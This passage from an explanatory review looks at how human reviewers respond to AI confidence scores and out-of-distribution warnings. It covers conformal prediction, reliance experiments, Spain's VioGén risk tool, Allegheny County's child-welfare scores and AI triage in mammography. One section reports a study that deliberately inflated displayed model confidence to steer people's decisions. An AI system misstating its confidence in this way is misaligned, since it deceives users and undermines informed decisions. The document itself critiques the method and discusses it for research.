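The sets may not even look less certain for unfamiliar inputs. If a network gives 99% to the wrong answer on an unfamiliar scan, the rule in the complaints example returns only that answer, which looks precise. Intervals around a predicted number have a similar problem. The basic version in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) adds and subtracts the same margin for every case, so the interval is as wide for an unfamiliar case as for a familiar one. More elaborate versions let the width vary, but the builder still has to check that it grows for unfamiliar inputs.

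The most direct correction is to recalibrate on recent local cases, so that the calibration scores are representative of those in use. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes this condition explicit. The builder has to wait until the true answers for those cases are known. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the builder can instead give more weight to calibration cases of the kinds that have become more common. The builder can also promise lower coverage. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) uses a target of 1 − α − η, where η allows for the departure from exchangeability. With an α of 10% and an η of 5 percentage points, the promised coverage falls from 90% to 85%.

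None of these corrections helps with the first case of an entirely new kind. The calibration data contain nothing like it to reweight, and nobody knows how large η would have to be, so a conformal system still needs a rule or an OOD detector to send such a case to a person.

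## How reviewers respond to confidence values and warnings

After a detector sends an unfamiliar case to a reviewer, the outcome depends on how the reviewer responds to the score and the warning. Researchers have tested this with online participants, physicians and loan specialists, with conflicting results. In one experiment, a warning reduced people's error by a third, but in others, alerts had no measurable effect on accuracy.

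### Adjusting every prediction by about the same amount

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people correct a model's predictions when some cases resemble the training data and others don't. They expected people to make similar corrections in both kinds of case, although unfamiliar cases should get larger corrections.

Suppose a model predicts how many days a repair will take, and its predictions are one day too low for familiar jobs and nine days too low for unfamiliar ones. A planner who sees only one kind of job can learn the right correction, but one who sees both and can't tell them apart might add four days to every prediction. The predictions would then be three days too high for familiar jobs and five days too low for unfamiliar ones.

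In the first online experiment, participants who saw a mixture of cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one kind. In a second experiment, a warning that a case's values were outliers reduced this deviation by 35% on average. An "endorsement", which marked the familiar cases instead, reduced it by 28%, and both together by 49%. If the two messages had worked independently, the combined reduction would have been about 53%, so each kept most of its effect when the other was present. In a third experiment, the messages also worked when values were only slightly outside the training range.

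One reason for the uniform corrections may be that people overestimate what the model takes into account. In an experiment on apartment prices, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), some participants wrongly assumed that the model accounted for unusual configurations. Someone who believes this has no reason to make a larger correction for an unusual case.

These are the best results for OOD warnings, but they come from numerical predictions, which a person can correct by any amount. A reviewer deciding whether to order a biopsy can only choose yes or no. The results also provide little evidence about how reviewers respond to a detector that is often wrong. In the invented office, only a third of the 80% detector's flags were correct, and reviewers might soon stop paying attention to them.

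### Alerts that radiologists did not need

*Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Radensky, Burson and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies that used mock-ups of a system that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. In the first, four radiologists and four other physicians judged 24 X-rays after two practice ones. Some X-rays looked like children's, and some of these carried an alert for unfamiliar input, with a short phrase and a red box.

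In the study by Radensky and colleagues, all four non-radiologists wanted the alerts in a future system, but only one radiologist did. The researchers suggest that the non-radiologists relied more on the model and so gained more from learning when it was less reliable. Four participants said they disregarded the model when they saw the alert. One physician found the alert a nuisance and said it was the AI "making an excuse for itself", and another had to read it several times to understand it.

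The physicians also disagreed about whether the system should withhold less reliable suggestions. Of the six the researchers asked, two didn't want to see them, while four still wanted them in at least some cases.

A study of eight people can show what clinicians might object to, but not whether a warning improves diagnoses. The second study measured accuracy with 33 radiologists, but tested only alerts for very high and very low confidence. Radensky and colleagues had dropped the unfamiliar-input alert because it was less popular with radiologists and seemed to need considerable redesign, so the second study provides no direct evidence about OOD warnings.

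Each radiologist rated how suspicious an X-ray looked on a seven-point scale, saw the model's prediction and confidence, and then rated it again. They did this for nine X-rays with the alert system and nine without it. The alerts didn't significantly change how far the second rating moved towards the correct answer, whether the model was right or wrong. The radiologists didn't significantly prefer either version.

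Participants had little room to improve, though. The researchers had kept only X-rays on which five expert radiologists agreed, and these were probably easy. Before seeing the model's output, participants were already right, on average, about seven of the eight X-rays with extreme confidence values. The alerts also repeated information already on the screen. One physician in the first study said, "Confidence of 97% said the same thing to me."

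### Trust, following the model less, and deciding better

Studies conflict partly because they measure different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of this research, lists trust as a subjective measure, usually self-reported by participants. Researchers measure reliance by how often people agree with the model or switch to its answer. To measure appropriate reliance, they have to separate cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong.

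In a hypothetical example, a reviewer answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 flagged cases, and the model is right about 60 of them. A warning reduces the number of cases in which the reviewer follows the model from 80 to 50, but different sets of cases could make up that 50.

| | No warning | Warning causes general distrust | Warning causes selective distrust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the model | 80 | 50 | 50 |
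| Followed it when it was right (of 60) | 48 | 30 | 45 |
| Followed it when it was wrong (of 40) | 32 | 20 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 56 | 50 | 80 |

If the warning makes the reviewer distrust the model in general, the reviewer accepts 12 fewer wrong answers but also rejects 18 more right ones, so the decisions get worse. The warning would still look successful in a study that reported only how often people followed wrong answers.

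Radensky and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Suresh and colleagues in which telling participants about a model's training data made them less likely to follow its wrong recommendations on abnormal images, but did not make them more accurate. Showing participants the model's class probabilities had the same result when these were all low and similar.

Park and colleagues presented an OOD detector's rating to users of health applications as a "confidence score". Participants trusted only the results with high scores and disregarded those with low ones. This is the right response if the detector is accurate, but it doesn't by itself lead to a better diagnosis. Someone who disregards a result still needs another way to find out what is wrong, and a person using an app at home may not have one. The label could also mislead users, because the detector rates how familiar the input is, not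 how confident the model is in its result.

General distrust can also come from training. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 people to identify fake hotel reviews with an AI system's help. Some participants first practised finding the system's mistakes in eight reviews, half of which came with wrong advice. These participants then relied on the system less, but not more appropriately. He, Bharos and Gadiraju suspect that seeing its weaknesses early led people to underestimate it. General warnings may still have some value, since Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that such a warning makes people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias as their own.

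People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they decide. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and revealed the AI's help in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing an explanation then raised participants' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but accuracy barely changed, at 48.8%. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants were less confident in their decisions when a forecast showed its uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task. Asking reviewers whether a warning makes them more comfortable with their decisions may therefore reveal nothing about whether the warning works.

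### Showing the model's confidence as a number

Numerical confidence can help people choose when to follow a model. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who saw the AI's confidence followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Showing them the AI's past performance instead tended to make them rely on it more even when it was wrong. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2020) as part of the evidence that showing a model's confidence for each case helps people match their trust to its reliability.

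But this doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which showing confidence failed to improve decisions because participants also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. It also cites a study in which verbal hedges lowered acceptance of answers without improving accuracy.

People's confidence in their own decisions also rises with the model's. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. The difference was small, but the AI's certainty affected participants' confidence more than the correctness of its advice did. A model that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar input may therefore make the reviewer more certain of the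 wrong answer.

Experience with a model can outweigh the confidence it displays. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* summarises work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that a model's stated confidence affects whether people believe its answer is correct, but that the accuracy people have observed has a stronger effect on whether they accept it. Reviewers in the invented office would base their opinion of the model almost entirely on familiar cases and might apply it to unfamiliar ones.

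Cohen and colleagues also tested a display that gives a probability for every possible answer. In one experiment, 80 people in four equal groups each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI that got about 60% of them right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed it when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
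| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of every answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Participants who saw the probabilities corrected more wrong answers than those who saw only the answer, but they also rejected more right ones, and overall accuracy was about the same. This resembles the general distrust in the invented example, though the groups were small. Participants who saw the language model's explanations did much better, but still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

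In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, participants who saw probabilities got 60.5% right. This was the highest score of any group, but it was not significantly higher than the scores of groups given other kinds of AI help. The probabilities came from a specialised network for the puzzles and from ChatGPT-5 for the law questions, and this difference may matter.

This display resembles a prediction set, but Cohen and colleagues did not test prediction sets, so their results do not show whether showing a reviewer "routine or soon" would help more than showing three separate probabilities.

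Another option is to let the AI decide some cases alone. For the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated after the experiment that a policy of accepting the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise keeping the participant's, would have been right 69.5% of the time. According to Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a 2023 economics paper by Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions and didn't allow for the overlap between those predictions and their own information. The paper concluded that unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI. Like CoDoC, a policy based on the model's confidence would still need a separate OOD detector.

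### How well people notice unfamiliar cases themselves

A warning matters less if reviewers can recognise an unfamiliar case without one. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested this with two datasets on whether defendants would reoffend and one on identifying people's professions from short biographies. They expected people to handle unfamiliar cases better than the model would.

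The results partly supported this. On familiar cases, people assisted by the AI tended to do worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases in the reoffending tasks, they occasionally did slightly better than the AI and were less likely to accept its wrong predictions. With the biographies, however, participants agreed with the AI more on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, so people evidently can't be relied on to become more sceptical of the AI when a case is unfamiliar. Interactive explanations, which let participants change the inputs and see how the prediction responded, made the AI seem more useful in the reoffending tasks but did not improve performance.

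Prevalence shift is even harder for people to notice. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with the help of two models. One model had been trained on data with too many dengue cases. It made it harder for participants to judge when to rely on the advice, whereas the balanced model helped them improve over time. The imbalance and people's tendency to neglect how common each disease is also made each other worse.

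Bad AI predictions tend to make even experts perform worse, according to *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary by researchers who have studied safety-critical work since 2020.

Reviewers leave some errors uncorrected even when warnings mark every error and nothing else. Harris and colleagues showed 130 people grids of 15 animal pictures that a model had sorted into cats and dogs, and gave them 18 seconds per grid. The model had mislabelled five pictures in every grid, and a yellow border for low confidence marked exactly those five. The mislabelled pictures were cats and dogs for one group, and squirrels and other small mammals that the model had never learned to classify for the other.

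The second group said they understood the model better and took slightly less time to correct each error (9.1 seconds compared with 9.6). But they corrected an average of 4.25 of the five errors, compared with 4.57 in the first group. The groups reported similar willingness to rely on the model. Harris and colleagues suggest that the obvious errors made people complacent, but add that the difference was small and could be spurious. Both groups had flags, so the experiment can't show how much the flags helped. Some participants checked every picture despite the flags, and one wrote that this "defeats the purpose of the algorithm".

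### Why the experiments disagree

A warning can improve a decision only if the reviewer would otherwise have been wrong and can do better after reading it. Radensky and colleagues' radiologists were mostly right already. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, participants learned which cases were doubtful but had no better answer of their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' participants were making avoidable errors, which they could reduce just by adjusting a number more in some cases than in others.

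The message also has to give reviewers useful new information. They learn very little from an alert that 97% is high confidence, whereas a warning that a case's values are outliers may give them a fact that is hard to see in the case itself. This would help explain why an OOD warning worked in one study and confidence alerts did not in another, but none of these experiments tested it by giving both messages to the same people on the same cases.

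Differences in scoring may exaggerate the conflict. A planner who corrects a prediction by four days when nine were needed has still reduced the error, but a reviewer who becomes somewhat more suspicious of a scan and still clears it has made the same mistake as before. Counting only final yes-or-no decisions could therefore hide a warning's effect. This can't explain the result from Radensky and colleagues, who used a scale that recorded small changes.

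This suggests that warnings help most when the reviewer has other evidence to consult. A housing officer who is warned that a complaint is unfamiliar to the model can phone the tenant, but a radiologist with only one ambiguous image may not be able to do much with the same warning.

How reviewers respond should also depend on how often warnings appear and how often they are wrong. Harris and colleagues' flags were always right. Radensky and colleagues chose their unusual images by hand and acknowledge that participants in their first study probably saw them unrealistically often. Neither situation is much like an office where reviewers see hundreds of flags a week, most of them false alarms.

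### Whether reviewers read "low confidence" as "low risk"

"Low confidence" and "low risk" can mean nearly opposite things. Radensky and colleagues used a confidence scale from 50% to 100%, where 50% meant that the model was completely unsure. If such a model is calibrated and answers "no pneumonia", the patient's risk of pneumonia is 46% when the model's confidence is 54%, but only 2% when its confidence is 98%. A reviewer who takes "low confidence" to mean "low risk" would therefore be wrongly reassured about the patient with the 46% risk.

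None of these experiments appears to test directly whether people make this mistake. Radensky and colleagues explained their scale to participants beforehand, which probably made the mistake less likely than it would be among hurried reviewers. Some indirect evidence is reassuring. People were less confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was low, and Park and colleagues' participants disregarded results with low scores. Both groups seem to have treated low confidence as a reason for doubt.

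However, people often confuse other probabilities that sound alike. von Felten and colleagues describe a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians have mistakenly given the 80% detection rate when asked for this figure. A screen that shows both "risk: 3%" and "confidence: low" could cause a similar mistake, so its designer shouldn't assume that reviewers will distinguish the two.

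### Whether to overstate the model's confidence

If people give good advice too little weight, a system could try to correct this by exaggerating its confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this idea. Participants answered questions about paintings, photographs of cities, sarcastic comments and people's incomes, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The advice, presented as a stand-in for an AI's, was the average of earlier participants' answers and was right about 80% of the time. Without the advice, participants were right 64% to 73% of the time, yet they changed their answers on only about half of the questions.

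The researchers fitted a model of how people respond to advice, then used it to find the distortion of confidence that should give the best final answers. If c is the true confidence in the advised answer, the displayed confidence is

1 / (1 + e^(−(αA + β))), where A = log(c / (1 − c))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the model's confidence unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1, it shows 60% as 80% and 80% as 92%.

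In new trials with 50 people per task, the distorted confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks in the United States. In Britain, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. This improvement was statistically significant in the combined data from both countries. The gain was larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate, which fits the idea that people were underusing good advice.

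That explanation also shows why the method is dangerous under distribution shift. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right about 70% of cases, and the model is right about 90% of familiar cases but only 50% of unfamiliar ones. Exaggerated confidence makes the reviewer adopt the model's answer in a random extra 10% of cases. Accuracy rises by 2 points on familiar cases and falls by 2 points on unfamiliar ones. If 97% of cases are familiar, overall accuracy still rises by almost 2 points, so the exaggeration would look beneficial in an ordinary trial despite making decisions worse on unfamiliar cases.

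The distortion also removes the low values that might have served as a warning. With β = 1, the display cannot show less than 73%, even when the model is completely uncertain. Vodrahalli and colleagues' best-fitting β was also large, and they take this to mean that advice below a certain confidence is of little use to people.

Exaggerating confidence values also raises a concern about honesty, because a reviewer who sees 80% when the developer knows the figure is 60% can't make an informed decision or explain it properly to a patient. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their method can mislead users, and say it is not currently suitable for practical use. They did not test experts or study how people adapt over time. Their participants also got no feedback on individual answers, so they couldn't discover the exaggeration. Reviewers at work might eventually discover it and start to discount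 every confidence value, including the accurate ones.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found a benefit from the opposite distortion, understated confidence. In its experiment, 300 novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and different groups saw understated confidence, calibrated confidence, or only the AI's answers. In a later test without the AI, only the group that had seen understated confidence was better calibrated than before. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect, but its accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did. Much of the change seems to have been general caution, although the group may also have learned something about which cells were hard to judge.

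The paper also cites an experiment by a different Li and colleagues (2025), in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's average confidence. Most of them were already overconfident, and the shift made their calibration worse. Exaggerated AI confidence could therefore improve immediate decisions while making reviewers less able to judge their own uncertainty when the model fails.

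Overstating confidence seems not worth the risk in a system that will meet unfamiliar inputs, and there are more honest ways to make advice easier to use. In a randomised experiment with loan specialists, Hoong replaced an exact risk score with a coarser signal, divided at a threshold derived from theory. The specialists made better decisions with it than with the exact score or the loan application alone. A coarse signal leaves out detail but doesn't have to state a false probability. It still needs a separate warning for unfamiliar inputs.

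## When a low score means that nobody reviews the case

In the experiments on warnings, reviewers saw every case and only had to decide how far to follow the model, whereas most cases in the invented office never reach a reviewer. Few real systems leave so many cases unread, but a low score can also reduce attention in less obvious ways.

### Dropped, rushed, delayed or less protected

The simplest way for a case to go unreviewed is a rule that drops low-scored cases. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe such a proposal from Norway. Software would read every scan first and send only those it rated high risk to a radiologist. Tests on 30,724 past examinations suggest that this could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

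Reviewers may also spend less time on cases with low scores. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a German study known as PRAIM, reports that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on others. Normal scans probably take less time to read anyway, so the tag may explain only part of the difference.

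Other cases wait longer for review. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical AI, describes a trial at four stroke centres, where software detected blocked arteries and alerted the team. Treatment began about 11 minutes sooner, but a patient whose blockage the software missed would not have benefited and might have waited behind patients it had flagged.

Finally, a person may review the case fully but then provide less protection because the score was low. This is the main risk with VioGén, the Spanish police's tool for domestic violence cases.

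### VioGén

VioGén estimates how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again after she has reported him. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer answers 35 questions on topics such as weapons, threats and jealousy. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, an organisation that studies algorithms, describes the score as a weighted sum of the answers, which is much simpler than a neural network. For most of its history, VioGén had five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high and extreme.

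The risk level determines what the police do next. According to El Español's *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad*, women at low risk get advice on protecting themselves and a phone call every 60 days. At medium risk, police make contact every 30 days and periodically patrol near the woman's home or workplace. At high risk, they make contact weekly and patrol frequently, and at extreme risk they protect her round the clock.

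The time between contacts can matter. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025) describes a woman in Benalmádena who went to the police in January 2025. Because she was rated medium risk, an officer had 30 days to follow up. She died in a fire at her home about three weeks after going to the police, who arrested her former partner. If she had been rated high risk, the follow-up would have come within a week.

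Officers can change the level but seldom do. In a 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, officials said that officers accepted the score about 95% of the time. The BBC traces this figure to a 2014 study, so it may not describe current practice. It also doesn't prove automation bias, because an officer who judged every case independently would often agree with a reasonable score. But officers have little room to disagree, since they can raise the level by only one step, even when their experience suggests two, as a police union representative told El Español.

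A low score can also influence judges. In 2016, a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately. The judge was supposed to be a check on the police assessment, but relied partly on the same score. But a judge in Málaga told the BBC that VioGén is only one of the things she considers, and that she sometimes grants orders to women at the lowest risk levels.

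According to the investigation in The Star, partners or former partners killed 990 women in Spain from 2007 onwards, and 247 of them had a VioGén score. The Interior Ministry declined to release those scores, but the reporters found them for 98 of the women in reports from a judicial agency. Of those 98, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk.

### How a good ranking can leave most deaths in the low group

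Nearly all the women in VioGén have low scores, so a score does not necessarily fail if 56% of the women who died had low scores. El País' *Dos agresores reincidentes en los 13 asesinatos de 2026* (2026) gives the number of active cases at each level in March 2026. The table combines these counts with invented death rates that rise steeply from one level to the next.

| Level | Active cases, March 2026 | Invented risk of death in a year | Expected deaths |
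| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 87,937 | 1 in 10,000 | 8.8 |
| Medium | 14,566 | 3 in 10,000 | 4.4 |
| High | 933 | 20 in 10,000 | 1.9 |
| Extreme | 25 | 100 in 10,000 | 0.3 |
| All | 103,461 | 1.5 in 10,000 | About 15 |

In this example, a woman at high risk is 20 times as likely to die as one at low risk, so the score ranks cases well. The low group still accounts for 58% of the deaths because it contains 85% of the women. Only the division between levels is invented. The total number of deaths is realistic, since El Español reports that 49 women died in 2025 and that about 30% of them were in VioGén.

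More generally, suppose a share L of cases is in the low group and the remaining cases are r times as likely to end in death. The low group's share of deaths is then

L / (L + (1 − L) × r)

With L at 85%, most deaths come from the low group unless the others are more than 5.7 times as dangerous.

Police protection can make the score look even worse on this measure, because preventing deaths among women at higher risk levels increases the low group's share of the remaining deaths. Suppose that, in the table, protection prevents half of the deaths that would otherwise occur at medium risk and above. Without it, those levels would have about 13 deaths instead of 6.5, and the low group's share would be 40%.

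We can't tell from the real figures how well VioGén ranks cases, because they describe different groups of women. The 55 of 98 comes from deaths in reports published between 2010 and 2022, while the 87,937 of 103,461 comes from a count of cases open at one point in 2026. The 98 are only the women whose scores appeared in the reports, out of 247 with scores. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. A proper comparison would follow all the women assessed in the same period and count the deaths at each risk level.

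Women with low scores also face harm short of death. According to the ministry's figures in The Star, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. The 14% rate is low only compared with the rates at higher risk levels.

### What went wrong with the low scores

Incomplete answers are a better-documented problem in these cases than OOD inputs. One woman told the New York Times that she repeatedly received a low score because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. Her score rose to extreme after she worked with a specialist lawyer. Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks after her low score, had been tired during questioning and wanted to go home. None of the reports shows that the women's answers were unlike those in the cases that VioGén's designers learned from, so these deaths are not evidence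 about OOD inputs.

If a frightened woman answers "no" to the questions about weapons and threats, her form looks the same as that of a woman in little danger, so an OOD detector would flag neither. Better interviews would help more, and Eticas recommends more specialised officers and legal and psychological support for women before they answer the questionnaire.

### The redesign and the dispute over it

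A redesigned system, VioGén 2, provides some of the missing information. According to El Español, it started in January 2025, connects 11 court and prison databases, and alerts police to men who abused earlier partners. It also has no "negligible" level. Women who would once have been rated negligible risk are presumably now rated low risk, so the low group may have grown without any change in the danger these women face.

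Officers may close a low-risk case only in exceptional circumstances. They must first meet the woman in person at least once and reassess her risk, and no court order may be in force or court decision pending. Since 2024, some closed cases have also stayed under supervision for at least six months. El País explained these rules after police arrested a man in Cantabria over the killing of his partner. He had two earlier convictions for domestic violence, and both of his VioGén cases were inactive. The woman had never reported him. Of the 1,356 women killed by partners or former partners since 2003, 1,054 had not reported their killers either, so most of the women killed had no score.

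The dispute continued in 2026. By April, 16 women had died that year. Seven of them were in VioGén, six at low or medium risk. Since 99% of the women in the system were at those two levels, this is almost no evidence about the score's accuracy. In October, Madrid's regional government asked the central government for an urgent review. It complained that four of the eight women killed in the region in 2025 had been at low risk, and a regional minister claimed that the algorithms don't work (Infobae, 2026). Four deaths in the low-risk group can't establish that, for the same reason. Madrid also complained about staffing, with an average of one protection officer per 100 women, which is a problem whether or not the score is accurate.

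VioGén also has defenders. According to government figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007, and the ministry says that only about 0.03% of 814,000 reported victims died after an assessment. Neither figure separates the effect of the score from that of the law, the patrols and other changes. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create VioGén, told the BBC that reporting and police protection substantially lower the chance of further violence. This may well be true even if the score allocates the protection poorly. Bolaños (2026) reports in *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* that a senior state prosecutor considers VioGén 2 a good tool, although the specialist units that assess victims are overloaded or do not exist.

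An independent audit with access to VioGén's data could settle part of the argument, but by 2025 nobody had done one. Eticas counted 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had gone to the police but had not been given a risk level that brought protection. López-Ossorio dismissed Eticas's audit because it had no access to VioGén's data. Eticas had offered the ministry a free internal audit, but the ministry never accepted.

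### Allegheny County's wrong scores

A fault in another public system shows what can happen when staff see the case as well as a low score. Workers on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide whether to send someone to investigate a reported family. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the part of the score that predicts removal from the home is 18 or more, they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

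For a time, the software misread some of the county's records and entered zeros in place of the true values. Zero is a valid number of past referrals, so a range check would not have caught the fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

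Workers investigated about 30% of the cases displayed with the lowest scores, but only a very small fraction of those whose recalculated scores were lowest, so many of the cases they chose had probably only appeared to be low-risk. Similarly, among cases displayed with scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with around 30% of the others. When the recalculated score meant that dropping a case required a supervisor's approval, workers were about equally likely to investigate the case regardless of the score they had seen.

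They were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases shown as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57% of those shown that way by mistake.

The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but afterwards they chose more high-scoring cases and fewer with low or moderate scores. Their choices seem to have been good. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of the families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

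De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original information was an important reason. Workers heard the allegation and could open the county's records, which held the correct history even when the score was based on wrong input values. They also knew how to read those records, because they had done the job before the tool existed. The screen showed them the score but not the input values. Showing those values might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

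The study is retrospective, so it can't show which of these conditions made the difference. Nobody randomly assigned wrong scores to cases, and the cases with underestimated scores may have involved unusually alarming calls. The recalculated score is still only the model's estimate, and the data on services exclude families nobody investigated. It is also unclear whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a less encouraging study of faulty sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offences but discount mistakenly harsh ones.

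Spanish officers using VioGén accept or change a risk level, whereas Allegheny's workers decide whether to investigate, and risk is only one of the things they consider. Comparing Allegheny's 30% with VioGén's 95% therefore doesn't show that American hotline staff are more independent than Spanish police. The contrast with the invented office is more useful, because every call in Allegheny reached a person before the score could exclude it.

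### One reader instead of two

Breast screening provides stronger evidence, because researchers have randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. In the Swedish programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the readers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scored examinations had a single reader.

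*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a last scheduled screening. If it is safe to do fewer readings of mammograms, interval cancers should not increase much.

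| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just inside that limit. This is good evidence that the new procedure was not much worse, but it does not establish that there were fewer interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the difference as a 12% reduction. The procedure also reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

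The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups of almost equal size, so both groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Many of the extra cancers would therefore have appeared more than two years later or never caused harm. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless cancers.

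The trial also compares two complete procedures, so it can't isolate the effect of a low score. If single readers missed some cancers with scores below 10, extra cancers found through the marks and the double reading of the highest scores could have offset those misses. In Norwegian data, the version of the software that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. MASAI's rule would have sent about 13% of the cancers found at screening and 55% of the interval cancers to one reader. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but the share of interval cancers with that score didn't change.

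Other triage studies have mostly had encouraging results, but with weaker designs. In PRAIM, which observed 463,094 women in a working screening programme without randomising them, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), known as the GEMINI study, modelled two rules that would give some mammograms one human reader instead of two. One would have saved 44% of the reading and missed one cancer that double reading found. The other, which used AI to triage negatives, would have saved 37% and missed none. Because these rules were only modelled, radiologists didn't know which scans the software had rated as low-risk, so the results can't show whether knowing would make them less attentive.

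*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) combines MASAI with two other prospective studies, but advises against using the combined figure because the three studies tested different ways of using AI. One replaced a radiologist with AI, and another added AI to a system with only one reader.

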